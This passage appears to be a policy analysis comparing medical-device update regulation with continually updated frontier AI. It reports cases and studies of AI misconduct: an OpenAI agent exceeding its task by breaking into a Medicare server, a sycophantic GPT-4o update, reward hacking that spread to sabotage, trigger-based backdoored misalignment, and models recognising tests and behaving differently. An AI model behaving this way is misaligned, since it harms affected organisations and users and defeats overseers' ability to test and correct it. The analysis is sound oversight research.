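Feng, Pennello and colleagues, including several FDA researchers, proposed a solution in *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022). In their scheme, the company learns only whether each update passed. Even that can influence later updates, because the company might propose one model after a pass and a different one after a failure. *T* updates therefore create 2ᵀ − 1 possible tests, which is 15 for four updates but about 4.5 quadrillion for 52. Dividing the acceptable risk equally among all of them would make approval practically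 impossible.

When an update is approved, the improved methods pass its share of the allowance on to later tests. They also account for the similarity between successive updates, which tend to succeed or fail together because they share much of their training data. In one method, the company describes a hypothetical updating procedure in advance, and the thresholds become easier to meet when its real updates resemble those the procedure would produce. In the paper's analyses, these methods controlled false approvals and approved substantially more good updates than earlier corrections did.

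Reusing a test set may also do less damage in practice than in the worst case. Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set for an image-recognition benchmark that researchers had reused for years (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019). Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the ranking of the models barely changed. They attributed the fall to slightly harder images rather than to overfitting from reuse.

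Replacing the questions avoids the problem but makes scores harder to compare. Suppose an old version scores 90% on last year's cases and 82% on this year's, while a new version scores 84% and 88%. Comparing each version's score from its own year would show a small decline, from 90% to 88%, even though the new version is 6 points better on this year's cases and 6 points worse on last year's.

*Learning, Potential, and Retention* (2026) proposes three measures to separate such effects in medical devices: how much the model has learned apart from changes in the test data, how much it could improve by adapting to the new data, and how much earlier knowledge it has kept. The third is particularly useful for continual learning because it can reveal catastrophic forgetting. The method is for models that learn in distinct stages, so it suits weekly updates better than changes after every conversation.

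### Why frontier tests wear out

A test for misplaced feeding tubes can remain useful for years, but tests of frontier models can become too easy much sooner. When Andy Zhang and colleagues introduced *Cybench*, a set of 40 hacking challenges, in August 2024, the best model solved 17.5% of them without guidance. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that the model scored about 100% and had saturated all of the company's current cyber evaluations. The scores aren't strictly comparable, because Anthropic gave its model repeated attempts, but the benchmark had lost most of its usefulness within 18 months.

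Saturated tests are least useful for enforcing capability ceilings. A test on which the model scores 99% can still detect a decline, so it remains useful for protecting existing abilities. But the score can't rise by more than one point, so a rule against three-point rises will never stop an update. Most of Anthropic's automated tests of AI research ability had stopped being useful for ruling out its next risk level, and the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. It would be hard to repeat such a survey every week and get independent answers.

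Errors in the test questions also matter when the permitted losses are small. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated that 6.49% of the questions in a widely used knowledge test contained errors, about thirteen times the 0.5-point margin. Testing both versions on the same questions cancels some of their effect, but a more accurate version can still lose points where the answer key is wrong.

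An assistant that learns from conversations can also learn the questions used to test it. If an outside tester sends hidden test questions through an ordinary account that has opted in to training, the next version of the model may learn from them. The developer can exclude the tester's account from the training data only if it knows which account to exclude, but the developer could then treat that account differently.

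Results also depend on how much effort the tester puts in. A model that solves a task in 2% of attempts has an 18% chance of solving it at least once in ten independent attempts, and an 87% chance in a hundred. For a fair comparison, a change plan has to fix the number of attempts, the tools and the computation, and the developer has to use the same settings for both versions. Even then, the test can underestimate the new version, which may need different instructions to show what it can do. The X-ray software doesn't have this problem, because it receives an image and either flags it or doesn't.

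Device regulators haven't resolved these difficulties for generative models. In a January 2025 webinar, FDA officials said the guidance on change plans applied to generative AI but contained no recommendations specific to it. That November, *FDA Perspective* (Guerrieri, 2025), a presentation on generative AI devices for mental health, still listed basic questions, including how specific the planned changes could be and what limits automatic updates would need.

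### When testing takes longer than the update cycle

Cursor could test and release a new Composer every five hours because its tests ran automatically. Some tests for dangerous capabilities need experts to probe the model, and a trial to see whether it helps novices with laboratory work can take weeks. If a full evaluation takes three weeks, the assistant updated weekly will have changed three times by the time the results arrive, and a model updated every five hours will have changed about a hundred times.

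Testers have been short of time even when releases were months apart. The Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to evaluate new models, compared with six months for GPT-4 (*OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*, 2025). One person who had tested GPT-4 said that some dangerous capabilities were found only after two months. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its staff, under time pressure, had used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the model's own evaluation infrastructure. The company acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence its own tests.

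Medical evidence can also be slow to arrive. Feng, Emerson and Simon describe a study of GRAIL's blood test for cancer, which compares the test's predictions with doctors' diagnoses over the following 30 months. A product updated weekly would go through 130 updates in that time. When tests of updates overlap, another version may go live while a candidate is still being tested, and the candidate then has to pass a comparison with that version too. Feng, Emerson and Simon propose planning these extra comparisons from the start and running them in order from the oldest version to the newest, stopping at the first failure.

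### Ways to keep testing in step with updates

The simplest remedy, releasing updates less often, can be applied to general AI just as it is to devices. Under the same assumptions, with four harmful updates a year instead of 52, the chance that at least one passes the test falls from 93% to about 19%. But each quarterly update would contain more changes, so it might be more likely to cause harm. Waiting also conflicts with training methods like Cursor's, which depend on frequent releases.

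A developer could instead run quick tests on every update and a full evaluation at intervals. The FDA's guidance offers some precedent, since it lets a company repeat only some of the original tests if it can justify the difference. The maker of a single-purpose device may be able to explain why retraining won't affect a particular function. That argument is much weaker for a general model, in which training for one task can alter unrelated behaviour. The illustrative plan repeats the full evaluation only after 26 updates, so a fault that the quick tests miss could remain in use for months. The developer could reduce this risk by running the full evaluation early whenever the quick results or the total amount of training passed a set limit.

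Developers of general AI could also adopt fresh hidden tests directly, since device makers already sequester their test data. A developer could replace part of the test set each month and run the reference version, the latest version and the candidate on the new questions. Engineers who saw only a pass or a fail would learn little about the test, but they would need separate questions to diagnose faults. New test material is harder to get than it is for devices, because hospitals produce new X-rays every day, while someone has to write each difficult chemistry problem, and fewer people can do so as the models improve.

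In a staged release, the developer gives an update to a small share of users first. One per cent of 100 million users is a million people, enough to expose failures too rare to find in advance. But this amounts to an experiment on those users. During the FDA's webinar, a member of an institutional review board, which oversees the ethics of research on people, asked whether testing updates under a change plan would need the agency's permission for a clinical investigation. An official said it would depend on the device and the data. He thought most such studies would probably not pose a significant risk, but companies might still have to work with review boards.

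A chatbot company can give an update to a million people without any such review, so staged release is easier for general AI than for devices. However, the device rules support it only for updates that have already passed their tests. A week with a million users also reveals only the faults that someone notices in that week, so it would probably miss a slow effect such as growing dependence on the assistant.

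## Monitoring, incident reporting and rollback at scale

Even careful testing and a staged release miss some faults, so medical device law gives makers duties that last as long as a product is in use. They must handle complaints, report serious events by fixed deadlines, and correct or withdraw a product that could hurt people. Frontier AI developers do some of this voluntarily, and a few recent laws and codes require parts of it.

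### What device makers do after release

A monitoring plan sets out what the maker will measure once a device is in use and which results will prompt action. The FDA's 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends such a plan. According to Guerrieri, this is because data drift can cause a loss of performance that is hard to notice. For some products a plan is compulsory. When the FDA authorises a new type of device through the De Novo route, it can set special controls that bind every device of that type. *Approaches for managing changes for AI-enabled devices* (Paulsen, 2024) gives the example of Sepsis ImmunoScore, which estimates a hospital patient's risk of sepsis within 24 hours. Its maker must have a plan for managing the software's performance after release. The FDA may impose similar controls on devices built on generative AI.

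Accuracy is hard to measure in use, because the right answer may not be known for weeks, if ever. In the meantime, makers can watch for indirect signs of drift. Suppose a hospital sends 2,000 scans a month to stroke-detection software, which normally flags 8% of them. One month it flags 12%, or 240 scans instead of about 160. The increase is almost certainly not due to chance, but it could come from a new scanner, a faulty update or a real rise in stroke patients. To find out, someone has to check the software's results against radiologists' diagnoses for a sample of flagged and unflagged scans.

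Users also notice faults, and the FDA's quality-system rules require device makers to review every complaint. A complaint is any written, electronic or spoken claim that a released device is deficient, for example in its safety or performance. The maker must decide whether to investigate each one, and record the reason if it decides not to.

Some complaints also require a report to the FDA. If the information reasonably suggests that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, the maker has 30 calendar days from learning of the event to report it. The same deadline applies to a malfunction that would be likely to cause death or serious injury if it happened again, even if nobody was hurt. The maker has only five working days if the event calls for action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health. The maker reports what it knows without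 having to establish the cause first, and sends a supplement when it learns more. Hospitals must also report deaths to the FDA and the maker, and serious injuries to the maker, within ten working days.

A manufacturer can fix a faulty device where it is (a correction) or take it away (a removal). If it does either to reduce a risk to health, it must tell the FDA within ten working days of starting. The agency generally treats such an action as a recall and classifies it by the level of danger, with Class I the most serious. A software recall may be an update or a warning not to use one feature, so the device often stays in the hospital.

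### How well the system works for AI devices

*More than algorithms* (Lyell et al., 2023) analysed 266 events involving machine-learning devices, reported between 2015 and 2021 in MAUDE, the FDA's public database of adverse events. Patients were harmed in 16% of them. Problems with the data going into the device contributed to 82% of the events. Only 7% involved the way people used the device, but these were about four times as likely to cause harm as faults in the device itself. A maker that monitors only its algorithm could therefore miss the more dangerous problems.

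Incident reports often don't make clear whether the AI was at fault. Handley and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports*, reviewed 429 reports about AI devices and judged that 108 might concern the AI, while another 148 contained too little information to decide. Babic and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked for reports on roughly 950 devices approved from 2010 to 2023. They found fewer than 1,000 reports, most of them about a handful of products, and concluded that the existing system couldn't properly assess the safety of AI devices.

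The devices with no reports may still have made mistakes. If software misses a clot and a radiologist later finds it, the hospital may treat the episode as an ordinary diagnostic delay. The database also doesn't record how many patients each device was used on, so researchers can't calculate an error rate from the number of reports.

*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 authorised AI devices with the FDA's recall records and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of the devices, or about 6%. The most common cause was an error in diagnosis or measurement, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall means that someone found a fault and acted on it, so a device with no recalls may be safe or may have had less scrutiny.

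Many of these early problems probably arose because the products had little testing in realistic conditions. *Current state of Food and Drug Administration-approved artificial intelligence/machine learning medical devices* (Loganathan, Friedman and colleagues) reviewed the public summaries of 1,016 authorised devices. Fewer than one in five mentioned prospective validation, in which researchers plan a study and then collect new cases for it. Most relied on old data or on comparison with an earlier product, which means many devices are first tested on new patients during their first months of use.

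The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asks how to measure the performance of AI medical devices in real use. Makers evaluate many of these devices mainly on past cases or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how a device will behave as patients, clinical practice and hospital systems change. The agency asked 15 questions, including which measurements people use, what should trigger a closer evaluation, and how to divide the work between experts and automated checks. Its asking such basic questions suggests that it had no established method to adopt. It was particularly interested in methods that hospitals or clinics already used at scale. The agency set a deadline of 1 December 2025 for comments and said it wasn't proposing any change in policy.

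### How frontier developers monitor their models

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice contains the nearest equivalent to a device monitoring plan. Developers that sign it commit to gathering information about their models' systemic risks after release, for example from user feedback and outside researchers. A developer could meet this commitment without tracking whether its assistant has become worse at everyday tasks such as explaining tax forms, because the commitment concerns systemic risk.

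AI developers have much more data than device makers do. Conversations with a hosted chatbot pass through the company's computers, so it can see within minutes whether people are rating answers lower or ending conversations sooner. But it has no reference standard to check the answers against. Nobody later confirms whether advice about a divorce, for example, was good, and a thumbs-down doesn't show what was wrong. Device makers must also review each complaint and record their decision, but no general rule requires AI developers to do so.

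For agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, developers also examine the reasoning a model writes before it acts. This may be getting less useful. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI found a substantial decline in how much GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning could reveal about possible misbehaviour.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, and according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

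The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally showed good results, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk and were researching emotional reliance. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI weighed these impressions against the good results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision.

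OpenAI had added thumbs ratings to the reward, and it also uses them as one of its measures in user trials. The good results were therefore less independent than they looked, as with Cursor's figures for Tab.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. It made no announcement because it expected users to find the change fairly subtle. Over the weekend its staff watched usage data and feedback, while users complained publicly. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT praised almost any idea and even supported delusions. By Sunday the company knew something had gone wrong. Late that night it changed the model's written instructions, which quickly reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it started restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to avoid causing new problems.

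In the terms of device regulation, the new instructions were a correction and the rollback was a removal. OpenAI completed both within about five days of starting the release, which is less time than a device maker gets just to notify the FDA of a correction. It could act quickly because it controlled every copy and still had the old version. The fault was also obvious to many users. If the model had instead become slightly too willing to confirm people's medical fears, without extravagant praise, complaints might have taken months to accumulate.

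A change plan would have stopped this update only if it had included a limit on sycophancy. OpenAI has since said it will add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases on the basis of expert judgement or indirect evidence, even when user trials look good. The second commitment is more useful against unexpected faults, because nobody will have written tests for them.

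### Deadlines for reporting AI incidents

Under the EU Code of Practice, developers report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where relevant, to national authorities. California and New York have each passed a law that requires reports to the state.

| Rule | What the developer must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
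| EU Code of Practice | A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | A death | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights protections | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | A critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
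| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | A critical safety incident | 72 hours |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. As with devices, the first report can be incomplete. The developer sends updates at least every four weeks while the incident is unresolved, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

All these deadlines are shorter than the FDA's usual 30 days, but the two state laws cover far fewer events. California's SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident. The first two are death or bodily injury caused by the developer losing control of a model, or by someone gaining unauthorised access to its weights. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its own developer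 to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. New York's law, as amended in 2026, largely follows California's. A device maker must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause serious injury, but the state laws don't cover most near misses by AI systems.

In September 2026, after Reuters reported unintended behaviour by OpenAI's agents on a wiki, the company said the industry had no clear standard for reporting misalignment during training, evaluation and deployment (Citizen Digital, *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*). OpenAI was preparing a voluntary framework, but some safety researchers told Fortune they doubted a voluntary one would be enough.

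### The agent in the Medicare portal

On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages tabled in parliament. The agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards of public models, had the task of researching medical spending. It first tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency. It then found that it could run commands on the Medicare server without a password by sending them through the public reporting page. It read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI's review found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

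OpenAI found its agent's breach of an Australian government health portal while reviewing past runs, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days after it happened. The team waited another 29 days, until 10 September, to email Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at its address for public tips about security flaws. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours, and the prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the breach only nine days after it was sent. *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (Cyprus Mail, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay and said an investigation would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

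If the 30-day limit for device makers had applied from 12 August, OpenAI would have met it by one day. But the company may have learned of the breach earlier in August, and even a few days' difference would have made it late. A five-working-day limit would have expired on 19 August, and California's 15-day limit on 27 August. None of these rules clearly applied. Nobody was hurt, so the breach probably wasn't a critical safety incident under California's law, and it's uncertain whether the EU's Code covers an unreleased model that entered an Australian website. CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that, in Australia, both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that the decision to notify was up to them.

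Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry on 6 October that the company had delayed contacting those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had learned that it was better to inform people even with partial information. The device rules follow this principle, since the reporting deadline starts when the maker learns of an event and the maker can supplement the report later. They also specify where a report goes, so its receipt doesn't depend on someone checking a public inbox.

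But no reporting deadline would have shortened the first 54 days, because OpenAI didn't yet know what its agent had done. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light without the company's email. A hospital can usually see that a patient has been hurt even if it misjudges the cause, whereas here neither the victim nor the developer noticed. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to have its models search about 50 petabytes of records for such events, and it had told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

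On 10 November Albanese announced that Australia would make AI companies report misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents, under legislation planned for 2027. The government review behind the announcement made a more cautious recommendation, to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry that they would welcome a duty to report.

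### What changes with a billion users

Suppose an assistant fails dangerously in one conversation per million. If 1.2 billion people each have one conversation a week, it will fail this way 1,200 times a week. A medical device with the same failure rate that analysed 10,000 scans a week would fail about once every two years. The same reporting deadline also allows more harm when more people use a product. The assistant's failures would affect about 5,100 people before a 30-day deadline, and about 500 before a 72-hour deadline.

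With over a billion conversations a week, a developer can detect a tiny change in anything it measures automatically, but rare failures that someone has to report are harder to detect. Suppose users report one in a hundred dangerous failures, and an update doubles the failure rate. If everyone had the update, weekly reports would rise from about 12 to about 24, which a careful company would probably notice. If only 1% of users had it, reports from that group would rise from about one every eight weeks to one every four. A staged release of a week or two would be too short to reveal the increase, and the company would learn of the problem only after giving the update to everyone.

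Hospitals buy software from different companies and install updates at different times, which limits how many patients a single mistake can reach. But a chatbot's developer can replace the model for everyone in a day or two. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and the company acknowledged that one default personality couldn't suit all of them. Once everyone has the new version, no group is left for comparison either. The developer could keep a random 1% of users on the reference version for several months to help reveal slow effects that a short staged release misses, although those users would go without any improvements.

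The largest difference may be in who reports harm. Hospital staff see both a device's output and what happens to the patient, and the hospital has a legal duty to report harm. When someone at home acts on bad advice from a chatbot, the company may have the conversation but doesn't know what followed, and a doctor or relative who sees the consequences may not have seen the conversation. In October 2025, for example, OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI can't tell from its logs alone how many of them ChatGPT helped, harmed or left unaffected.

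Some harms are too small to report individually. If an update made an assistant slightly worse at judging when a symptom needs a doctor, a few thousand people might seek treatment later than they should have, and each case would look like bad luck. Device researchers can sometimes find such patterns in hospital records, but nobody routinely links chatbot use with health outcomes. Regulators could ask clinics, schools and crisis lines to record when a chatbot seems to have contributed to a serious event. These reports would be incomplete, as hospital reports are, and collecting them would raise privacy problems, but they would come from people who see the outcome.

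### When rollback fails

OpenAI could restore the earlier GPT-4o because the faulty version ran on its own computers, but a developer can't roll back copies of the weights that other people hold. Medical device makers keep records of where their products went, so they can contact hospitals during a recall. A developer that publishes its model's weights doesn't know who has downloaded them, and people may already have trained new models from them. It can publish a corrected version and ask people to switch, but it can't make them. The same problem arises if the weights are stolen, and whoever has them is then less likely to cooperate.

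Rolling back to an earlier model also doesn't undo what an agent has already done, such as sending an email or making a payment. The Medicare agent's test file was on a server that OpenAI didn't control, so only the agency's staff could properly check and clean the system. The developer therefore needs a log of each agent's actions and a way to identify and contact everyone those actions affected. Limits on what an agent may do without approval are more dependable, because they apply before harm occurs.

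Persistent memory can preserve a fault after a rollback. Suppose a sycophantic model notes that a user is a gifted investor who dislikes warnings about risk. After the rollback, the older model reads this note and leaves out the warnings too. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. If the system labels each note with the version that wrote it, the developer can remove or review the faulty version's notes. Removing them will also delete useful information, and either approach may miss later notes that repeat the mistake.

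Rolling back a model that learns from its users does not remove the faulty version's influence from the training data. If that version was in use for three weeks, the conversations from those weeks reflect its behaviour and people's reactions to it. The developer has to exclude them from later training, or the restored model may relearn the fault. If the developer discovers the fault after 20 more weekly updates, returning to the last good version discards everything the model has learned since, including any security fixes.

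Finally, a rollback is also an update, and it can harm people who have adapted to the newer version. Nurses who have adjusted to a monitor with fewer false alarms, for instance, would have to change their habits again. People can also become attached to a chatbot's manner. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, many users protested, and some described losing a companion. Within days, the company restored the old model for paying customers. The same could happen when a developer withdraws a version for being too agreeable, since the users who depend on it most may be the ones it was harming. Withdrawing it gradually might distress them less than a sudden withdrawal, but would expose them to the harm for longer.

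## When tests cannot establish what a model is aiming at

Monitoring and rollback depend on someone noticing that a model has gone wrong. GPT-4o's flattery came to light within days because users could see it. A model would be much harder to deal with if it had come to pursue something its developer didn't intend but behaved well whenever someone checked it. Device regulation has no real procedure for this, because it has rarely needed one.

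### What a device test takes for granted

A test of the feeding-tube software relies on the assumptions that the reference standard gives the right answer and that the software handles a test image exactly as it would a patient's.

The first assumption is already doubtful in parts of medicine because experts disagree. Joann Elmore and colleagues (*Diagnostic Concordance Among Pathologists Interpreting Breast Biopsy Specimens*, 2015) compared the diagnoses of 115 pathologists with an expert panel's consensus. The pathologists matched the panel 75% of the time overall, but only 48% of the time for atypia, abnormal cells that may signal a higher risk of cancer. Software that disagreed with the panel on such a case might not be wrong.

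Developers also use proxies when the outcome that matters is hard to measure. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, 2019) studied software that chose patients for extra care by predicting their treatment costs. The health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the software underestimated Black patients' needs. Correcting this would have raised their share of those selected from 17.7% to 46.5%. The software could still have passed a test of its cost predictions.

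The second assumption can fail if people design a product to cheat. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and fully controlled pollution only during them. Researchers measured the cars' emissions on the road and found up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

Medical software can pass a test for the wrong reason even if nobody designed it to. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues found that models trained to detect pneumonia could also identify which hospital an X-ray came from. This helped their scores because pneumonia was much more common in one hospital's images than in another's. Testing at an unfamiliar hospital exposes the shortcut, since the model doesn't behave differently when it is being tested.

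### Why good behaviour may not be enough

A goal here means a stable tendency to bring about certain results across different situations. It doesn't have to involve consciousness or anything like a wish.

Acceptance tests record what a model does in a sample of situations, and two models with different goals can behave the same way in all of them. An assistant that aims to help people and one that aims to earn high ratings will both answer accurately while a competent grader is checking. Their answers differ when a flattering falsehood would earn a better rating. If training after release turned the first assistant into the second, its test scores could stay the same.

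Different goals can, as a matter of logic, produce the same test results. The argument's other premises are empirical. Ordinary training would have to produce unwanted goals, later training would have to change them without affecting the scores, and, in the most worrying version, the model would have to recognise tests well enough to behave differently in them.

The value of passing a test depends on how often a model with a harmful goal would also pass. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that an update has given its model such a goal, and that a model without one passes 99% of the time. If a model with the goal would pass only 20% of the time, a pass lowers the developer's estimate from 5% to about 1%. If it would pass 97% of the time, a pass lowers the estimate only to 4.9%. Adding more questions of the same kind would help if the problem were a small sample, but not if a model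 with the goal would pass those too.

### Narrow training with broad effects

*Emergent Misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence that training can change a model's behaviour well outside the training task. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. On eight selected questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers, such as saying that AI should enslave humanity, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the researchers kept the same code but rewrote the requests so that users asked for insecure code for a security class.

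In another version, the training examples contained insecure code only when a marker appeared in the request. That model gave misaligned answers when the marker was present and otherwise behaved normally. A tester who didn't know about the marker would have found almost no sign of the misalignment.

Later work makes the effect look less mysterious. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, tested 12 combinations of models and training sets on 822 questions. They measured how close each question was to the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned models behaved worse on questions closer to the training data, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Changing the format of the training data but not its content reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

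A developer could use this result to choose test questions before an update, concentrating on those closest to the new data. That would suit a device with a narrow use. It would narrow the search less for an assistant trained on a week of general conversations, because that data is close to much of what people ask.

Susceptibility also varies between models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compares eight open models and finds the two newest least susceptible overall, though the other six show no consistent trend with age. Deception increased in all eight. For Gemma 4-31B, one of the two newest, the shift in deception was 0.425, more than five times its aggregate shift of 0.079. A change plan that limited only the aggregate shift could miss such an increase in deception.

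Filtering the training data may not keep an unwanted trait out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by fine-tuning it on insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed any sequence containing one of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Another model trained on the remaining sequences could still become misaligned. The effect depended on the two models being closely related, but successive versions of one assistant usually are. Conversations with users contain the assistant's own answers, so training on them could pass a trait from one version to the next even if the data looks harmless.

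Harmless training can also weaken refusals, as Qi and colleagues showed for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) found the same effect after fine-tuning two small open models on correct medical advice. The refusal rate on harmful requests fell by 19 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 31 points for Qwen3.5-9B with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. Kaplan hadn't planned these comparisons and used only 35 requests, so the exact figures are uncertain.

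### A changed model with level scores

Kaplan's main experiment comes closest to testing whether a model can change while its scores stay the same. He trained versions of Qwen on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. Then he gave each version 30 situations, each worded six ways, in which it could accept more resources, access or autonomy than its task required. The aligned response was to decline. He asked each version every test question twice to measure how much the results varied by chance.

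The table compares each version with one trained only on correct advice. The last row shows a measure of the model's internal activity that researchers associate with power-seeking, as a percentage of the shift that fully harmful training produced.

| Share of harmful answers in training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in aligned responses, reasoning on (points) | 0 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 12.1 |
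| Fall in aligned responses, reasoning off (points) | 4.7 | 15.0 | 30.4 | 36.1 | 42.9 |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning on | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful answers to new medical questions, reasoning off | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |
| Shift in the internal measurement | 20% | 49% | 71% | 94% | 100% |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers was indistinguishable from the one trained on correct advice, but it behaved far worse with reasoning off. Even 256 tokens of reasoning, often cut off before the model had finished, removed about four-fifths of the difference.

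Kaplan found misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer in fewer than 2% of cases, so the model doesn't seem to have been hiding a plan. One possible explanation is that his training examples contained no reasoning, so they mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Another is that reasoning gives the model's original safety training more influence.

A model can therefore change substantially and still pass its tests, at least if it is small and was trained on large amounts of harmful advice. Ordinary users' conversations would rarely be three-quarters harmful. Kaplan also found the change easily after testing the model with a different reasoning setting. But companies often shorten or disable reasoning to save money, and an update tested only with reasoning on could fail when a customer turns it off. Confining learning to a small module wouldn't have prevented the change,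 because Kaplan trained only a small set of added weights. Removing those weights would undo the change, but someone would have to detect it first.

Kaplan also describes an experiment closer to commercial training, in which MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) had a model learn to cheat on the rewards for coding tasks. The model then became misaligned on six other evaluations, including one for sabotage. Further safety training with chat-style prompts made its chat answers look aligned, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. Composer also learned to exploit its reward, though Cursor has published nothing to suggest that this led to wider misalignment.

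### Drift through memory and long tasks

A model's effective goals can also change while its weights stay fixed. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) tests agents on the same tasks with no memory, neutral memories and biased memories, using fixed rules to judge whether they chose worse tool settings. Biased memories consistently caused serious deterioration in every model, while neutral ones caused little. Testing the agents only with an empty memory would have missed the problem.

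Some of this bias can arise without anyone planting it. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) explains how repeated summarising can alter stored information. A mild preference might grow stronger each time an agent summarises its notes, and accumulated errors can move the agent away from its original instructions.

Recent agents are fairly resistant to direct pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), researchers told models to maximise the profits of a fictional hedge fund, then pressured them to pursue something else. Most of the strongest models kept to their goal. But when given the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted the same way. An organisation that passed unfinished work from an old model to a new one could cause the same problem.

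Drift doesn't necessarily keep growing. *Drift No More?* (2025) finds that departures from the intended behaviour levelled off during long conversations, and that simple reminders of the goal reduced them. These four papers concern goals given to the model in words, and none follows a frontier model through months of weight updates from its users. The most direct worry, that such updates would gradually change what the model itself aims at, remains largely untested.

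### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported on an attempt to train OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. The rate of covert actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But references to being tested also became more common in the model's reasoning, and experiments showed that this awareness accounted for part of the improvement. Evaluation awareness can also increase when nobody is trying to produce it. In an experimental training run without the new safety training, the share of cases in which the reasoning mentioned an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6%.

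Evaluation awareness is also widespread. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports it across 37 open models from seven families. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that a simple classifier can separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the internal activity of each of the six models examined. The classifier scored above 0.7, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model's internal activity may therefore distinguish tests from ordinary use even if the model never mentions a test.

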